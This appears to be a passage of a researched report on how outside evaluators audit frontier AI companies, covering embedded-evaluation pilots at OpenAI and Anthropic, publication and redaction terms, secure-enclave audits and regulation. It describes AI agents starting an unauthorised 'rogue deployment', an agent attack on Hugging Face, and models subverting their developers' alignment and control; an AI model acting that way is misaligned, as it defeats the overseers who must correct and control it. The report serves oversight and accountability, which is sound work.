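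METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months.

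The attack on Hugging Face in July fits METR's conclusion fairly well, although OpenAI itself had started the agents involved.

An outsider with an API could have studied the agents' means, at least for released models, but only the companies had the information about safeguards needed to judge the agents' opportunity. METR also used results from a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which embedded testers simulated attacks.

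The four companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

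A company could also leave silently at any point until it had approved the use of its information. If five companies had started and the one with the weakest safeguards had left, the report would have described four companies with stronger safeguards on average than the original five, and readers could not have corrected for this. METR offered this option to get companies to take part in a process that had no template, and it says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

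### The pledges of September 2026

After details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" to commit the company to embedding evaluators. Then, on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Outside experts soon replied with an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter is detailed and sets conditions for the companies to meet first.

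At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might not amount to much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the companies' decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that developers should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

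1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency toward it.
3. Models never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are precise enough for evidence to count against them. Apollo needs access to training records to test the first, and to logs of employees' everyday use to test the third.

### The arrangements that followed

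Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says the work will include testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. In October, Anthropic brought in a team from METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and says it is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

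OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Two of the evaluators have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

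| Evaluator | Time and staff | Models and data | Question | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Do models try to subvert their developer, and would anyone notice? | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
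| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's own tests and monitors miss? | Under OpenAI's general rules on publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, on site | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many transcripts | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
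| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform | How can OpenAI monitor and debug training runs? | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some public |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, on site since October | Internal tools, with "employee-like" access | How risky are Anthropic's models and practices? | No veto, but Anthropic may require some redactions |

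Critics say OpenAI's program falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also thinks the program doesn't meet the pledge.

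OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". This is consistent with what the critics say, because access can be deep in one area and absent elsewhere. An evaluator confined to one area also can't follow a problem from one team to another, as an employee can.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

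OpenAI's announcement of the pilot doesn't settle the dispute. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, without saying who would decide what was relevant. It also described a second stage, so it may consider a narrow first stage consistent with the plan. But the announcement refers to models and checkpoints in the plural, and its four claims cover testing and internal use as well as training. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't assess most of what OpenAI said Apollo would. The two sides could largely resolve the dispute by publishing the part of the agreement that defines the scope.

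Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Suppose, for example, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that training rewarded subversion, and that any such problem would be in just one of ten equally likely parts of the training. If Apollo checks one randomly chosen part, and would certainly notice a problem there, finding nothing should lower the reader's estimate only to about 47%. Checking five parts and finding nothing would lower it to about 33%. If OpenAI knew where the problem was and gave Apollo a different part, finding nothing shouldn't change the reader's estimate at all.

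A narrow assessment can still produce useful evidence if the rule for choosing what it covers is sensible and public. METR's first assessment at OpenAI also covers a single training run, but OpenAI chose its largest run and said so in advance. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and readers will know from the start that the results don't cover smaller ones.

### What employees may tell evaluators

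Employees know things that nobody has written down, including which records are worth reading. Von Arx told NPR that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed able to have these conversations.

Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee contacts Apollo, its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people with the most worrying information, because they couldn't discuss it with an evaluator without their employer knowing. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to additional employees.

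Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be repeating a rumour or describing a project they don't know well. An attestation makes the company responsible for the statement, and the company has more to lose by confirming something false than an employee has by misremembering.

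The drawback is that OpenAI can choose what to confirm. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things that it can't check elsewhere, five reassuring and five worrying. If OpenAI confirms all five reassuring things and one worrying one, the published evidence will be five to one in the company's favour.

Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. In the example, readers could learn that four statements were missing, but not whether those statements were worrying or the employees had simply been wrong.

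It is therefore important that Apollo can establish a finding independently. If an employee says that a training run rewarded deception, Apollo can look for evidence in that run's records, provided they are within its scope, and publish what it finds, subject to redaction. The narrower the scope, the more Apollo depends on OpenAI to confirm what employees say.

### Control over publication

On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both worried that findings might reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

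Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR would publish its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that Anthropic can still require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic says some of the information evaluators see could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. These are reasonable grounds for removing particular passages but not for vetoing a whole report, because a company can usually protect a secret without suppressing the conclusion.

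METR's 2026 publications show how much these rights varied, even for a single evaluator. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms agreed before the October announcement. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well.

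| Publication | What the company could do | What METR could or did disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave before approving its use | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Approve or reject the post, through OpenAI's communications and legal team | That OpenAI's approval was required |
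| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| Automated R&D review, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

The terms depended on the agreement behind each project and didn't improve steadily. OpenAI had no right to approve the May report, but the June post required its approval.

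Anthropic made no redactions to the October misalignment review, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't weaken this review, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated a harsher one, because a company with a veto over publication can keep readers from learning that a review exists. A right to redact is safer for readers than a veto, since the report still appears and the evaluator may be able to say what kind of information is missing.

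### Whether readers can correct for what is missing

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Its reports are supposed to list the questions it couldn't assess. How much this helps readers depends on why an assessment is missing.

When evaluators have seen evidence they can't publish, their conclusions already take it into account, so readers who trust their judgement don't need to adjust for its absence. In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact didn't prevent METR from publishing that second judgement.

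Readers who doubt METR's judgement are worse off, because they can't weigh the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Evaluators' conclusions can't take into account material the company refuses to provide. Transluce has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then give a reassuring finding less weight if records were withheld, but they still won't know what those records contained. Assuming the worst would be too harsh, because a company may withhold even favorable records to keep them from competitors.

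Transluce's agreement also prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI set this rule before the work began, so it can't use the rule to hide only unfavourable results about released models. But the rule keeps findings about internal-only models from the public, even though internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can check whether the public version is misleading. The committee is, however, part of OpenAI's own governance.

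Meta-transparency doesn't help with records that the evaluators never learn about, because they can't report being refused something they didn't know to ask for. To look for missing records, they need a second source, as the Hugging Face investigators had when they traced random messages back to transcripts. An embedded team could pick random entries from the company's computing records and check whether each matches a training run it has been told about.

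Evaluators could also make their statements about redactions more informative by saying how many there were and giving a general reason for each, which would usually reveal no secrets. Readers would have less reason to worry about twenty cuts that protect security details than about twenty cuts to a section on failed safeguards.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

OpenAI chose its four evaluators. It also has to approve the individual Transluce employees who work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to do some screening of people who will see its secrets, but if it controls the selection, it can avoid its toughest critics. OpenAI doesn't seem to have avoided critics entirely, since Apollo complained publicly within weeks about the access it had been given.

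*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about AI catastrophes, and such views might affect how an evaluator interprets ambiguous evidence. Using several organisations with different outlooks would reduce this problem, especially if two of them examined the same records separately.

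METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though companies have given it access and let it use their models for free. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

Anthropic will pay Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the team doing this work might.

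Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contract job for OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. The work may make models safer, but it provides less outside scrutiny than an assessment written for the public.

Even unpaid evaluators depend on companies for future access. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, whose weights anyone could download. METR can therefore keep evaluating some models without their developers' help, but it would lose most of its current work if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating.

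METR says in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships influenced both the option to leave silently and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

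That comment may be less true since September, because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to work with evaluators and would be embarrassed if respected ones walked out. But the next agreement can still depend on how the company receives the current report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so they may be negotiating it while Transluce writes up the six-week pilot. OpenAI could remove much of the resulting pressure on Transluce by committing to the second assessment before it sees the first report.

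## Reasons for limiting access, secure alternatives and legal duties

METR, Apollo and Transluce all accepted limits on what they could see or publish. Some of these limits may spare companies embarrassment, but developers also have serious reasons to restrict access. Most of these reasons apply to only one or two forms of access.

### Weights that nobody can take back

The case for restricting access is strongest for open weights, because a developer can't filter or shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If a developer learns that a model behind an API can help people make weapons, it can do either within hours.

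People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. RUSI cites research that used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It also describes WormGPT, a cybercrime tool whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on material about malware.

Sharing weights only with approved researchers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Meta tried this with its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If each of 100 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

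The argument for withholding weights is weaker when a similar model is already open. Since the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, withholding weights often delays open access to similar capabilities by only a few months. The delay can still be worthwhile, for example if software companies use it to fix flaws that the new model can find. The argument isn't a reason to restrict APIs or to stop evaluators from working on the developer's own computers.

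### Theft, copying and trade secrets

A thief who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it without monitoring. The risk of theft is a reason not to give evaluators their own copies, because each copy is on another network that someone has to defend. A small nonprofit probably can't match the security of a large AI company.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's API. Distillation is a poor reason to deny evaluators ordinary queries, because any paying customer can send the same ones. It is a better reason to be careful about sharing raw chains of thought and token probabilities, which give a copier more to learn from. Contracts can forbid evaluators to train models on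 what they receive, and developers can log and cap their queries, as long as the cap is high enough for the tens of thousands of conversations needed to find rare failures.

Internal records can help a rival build a similar model without stealing the weights. RUSI gives the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing information about the company's AI data centres. Conversation logs are also sensitive because they contain personal information that users may not want outsiders to read.

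Evaluators can read such records on the company's premises, with users' names removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests showing the most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise them. Summaries are riskier for the audit because the AI system can make mistakes, as AI readers did in the Hugging Face investigation.

The hardest problem is what evaluators remember. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo has tested models from both. An evaluator who learns that a training method failed at one company could steer a rival away from it just by not asking about it, and encryption can't prevent that.

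RUSI suggests non-compete clauses covering intellectual property, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. An evaluator could also use separate teams for rival companies, though this is difficult when few people are qualified. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, so the risk of sharing them with evaluators is probably manageable, although a single idea about training may be worth more to a competitor than anything in a company's accounts.

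The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. This is true, but it doesn't determine how much outsiders need to see. OpenAI's own staff had the message board records and still didn't stop the attack on Hugging Face.

### RUSI's table of risks

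In May 2026, RUSI published a matrix of the security risks from different kinds of evaluator access to closed models. It drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The table shows five of the matrix's eight risk columns. A dash means RUSI listed no risk.

| What the evaluator can access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
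| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes allowed | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Internal test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
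| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The other columns cover harmful use of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that stay active after a project ends. RUSI rates the last risk high for changes to internals, connected tools and infrastructure. It is also one of the easiest to fix, since developers can make accounts expire automatically.

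A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. RUSI calls the ratings indicative, and many of its examples involve criminals, customers or employees rather than evaluators.

The ratings also don't show how much risk an evaluator adds. RUSI rates the risk of bypassing safeguards through queries as high, but once a model is public, anyone with an account can try to bypass them. The rating matters more before release, or when the evaluator gets a version with fewer safeguards.

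RUSI considers permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. This includes fine-tuning, which is one of the best ways to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. But an evaluator can tamper with the model customers use only if the developer lets the evaluator work on that copy. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's computers and the developer then deletes it, most of the tampering risk disappears. RUSI similarly recommends fine-tuning in an isolated environment.

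### Studying weights without seeing them

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes giving evaluators close to white-box access in practice without letting them copy the weights. The proposal combines confidential computing, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" and a controlled route for exporting results.

Confidential computing uses chips that encrypt the data in their memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The protected area is called a secure enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can share one. Together with the ICML design, an evaluation would work roughly like this:

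1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that is actually running. Both sides check that it matches what they agreed, a process called attestation.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The evaluator requests analyses through the interface, which returns measurements of the model's internals but never the weights.
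5. The export system checks the results and limits how much information leaves.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a very similar design from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Its interface would let evaluators record activations, change them and calculate gradients with respect to the input. In models made of many specialised parts, evaluators could also see which parts process each token. The interface would support most of the methods researchers used to study Leela's look-ahead. Evaluators couldn't freely retrain the model, so they would need a separate arrangement for fine-tuning.

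The ICML paper also describes three ways to set up the system, which differ in whom the two sides have to trust. According to the paper, confidential computing is ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

Pour Demain has tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Encryption made the model about 7% slower in ordinary use and 33% slower when a tool was recording its activations. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives a slowdown of 5–7%, which applies only to ordinary use.

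The recording tool causes most of the delay. In a comparison on another model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with encryption as well. Evaluators would face most of this slowdown on any hardware, so speed isn't a good reason to refuse them an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells the enclave software, think a better-designed tool could avoid some of the slowdown.

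### The first tests with closed models

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute took part in an early trial in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation itself took less than two hours. But the trial used GPT-2, whose weights were already public, and only five rows of test data.

Google went much further in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used safety questions that no model had processed before, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore.

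Test questions need to stay secret because a developer that sees them can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do particularly little to protect evaluators' secrets.

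This was still a black-box test, because AVERI received the model's answers but not its activations. AVERI also had to trust Google, because it couldn't inspect some of Google's proprietary code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users from a dishonest cloud provider, but here the provider was also the developer under evaluation. Running the test on another company's cloud would reduce this problem. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work for Google, disclose these weaknesses and plan to address them.

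An enclave also can't show by itself that the model inside is the one customers use. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors know they are testing "the correct weights", but this is true only if the auditors can compare the weights' fingerprint with one from the public service.

### Export limits are also a filter

The export system has to limit activations as well as weights, because evaluators can sometimes calculate weights from activations. If one step of a network multiplies a list of activations *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce *y*, someone with enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. Outsiders used a related method to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models through an API.

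A cap on exported data protects against every method of this kind, since nobody can reconstruct more information than they receive. At two bytes per parameter, a 744-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.5 terabytes. An evaluator exporting one gigabyte a day would need about four years to copy the whole model, or about a year for a less precise copy at half a byte per parameter.

The same cap also makes it much harder for evaluators to look for something unexpected, though it hardly affects planned tests. If a model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, stored at two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up 1.3 megabytes. One gigabyte therefore holds the activations for about 760 tokens, roughly a page of text. By contrast, an evaluator who already has a lie detector could run it on a million conversations inside the enclave and export all the scores in two megabytes.

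Rules about content can distort the evidence more. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 109 conversations when only ten were deceptive. An evaluator who could export that total but not the transcripts would report a rate almost 11 times too high. The evaluator could catch the mistake by reading the flagged conversations inside the enclave, if the rules allowed it.

The timing of the developer's decision also matters. In the system Trask and colleagues describe, both sides approve the code before it runs and choose in advance who will receive the result. The developer can refuse an analysis, but it can't block the result after seeing it. If the developer could review each result before export, the results would be curated output, however deep the analysis behind them.

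A developer could make the filter visible by publishing the export rules in advance and letting evaluators report how many analyses and results it refused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that secure systems can allow much deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but that practice lags behind what is possible.

### What the assurance levels require

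An enclave can help an auditor understand a model, but it can't show whether staff respond to alarms or whether the company is hiding a training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers the whole company in its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. Each level in the table includes the access from the levels listed above it.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Rough cost |
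| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API to several versions, chain of thought, token probabilities, switchable filters | Written statements, list of key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, removal of all safeguards | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, some training data, interviews across teams | $1 million or more |
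| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system or decision, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware | Several independently chosen audit teams, inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

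At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they mostly take the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, so they can detect cherry-picked results. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical. An AAL-3 audit can uncover most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. An AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even small hidden runs by a company determined to cheat.

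The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but if it covers only one part of one model's training, as Apollo's head of research says, its scope falls well short.

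AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic therefore couldn't qualify, however much Accenture was allowed to see.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards. But the Code doesn't define appropriate access, so companies and evaluators have to negotiate it.

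Under the Code, each company chooses its own evaluators. It doesn't need them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Companies report to the EU's AI Office in detail, but they must publish only summaries, and only where these help others assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out commercially sensitive information.

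California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires disclosure but not an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. The developer decides whether to hire evaluators and what to show them.

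Developers can redact SB 53 documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years and describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Readers should therefore learn more about what is missing than readers of the Frontier Risk Report, where companies could remove supporting details without any note in the text.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer hires the auditor. A compliance audit also does not establish whether a model is safe, because a company could follow its published framework exactly even if that framework is weak.

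The White House Accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed in December. By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

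The companies choose the auditors. None of these commitments specifies what the auditors may see, when they have to finish or whether anyone will publish their findings. The companies only have to publish the timetable for safety controls. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the auditor has seen anything.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. Two companies could both claim to have kept the same promise even if one hired an experienced team and gave it grey-box access for six months, while the other hired the firm that designed its safety controls and showed it only documents.

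Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the voluntary accord into binding regulation.
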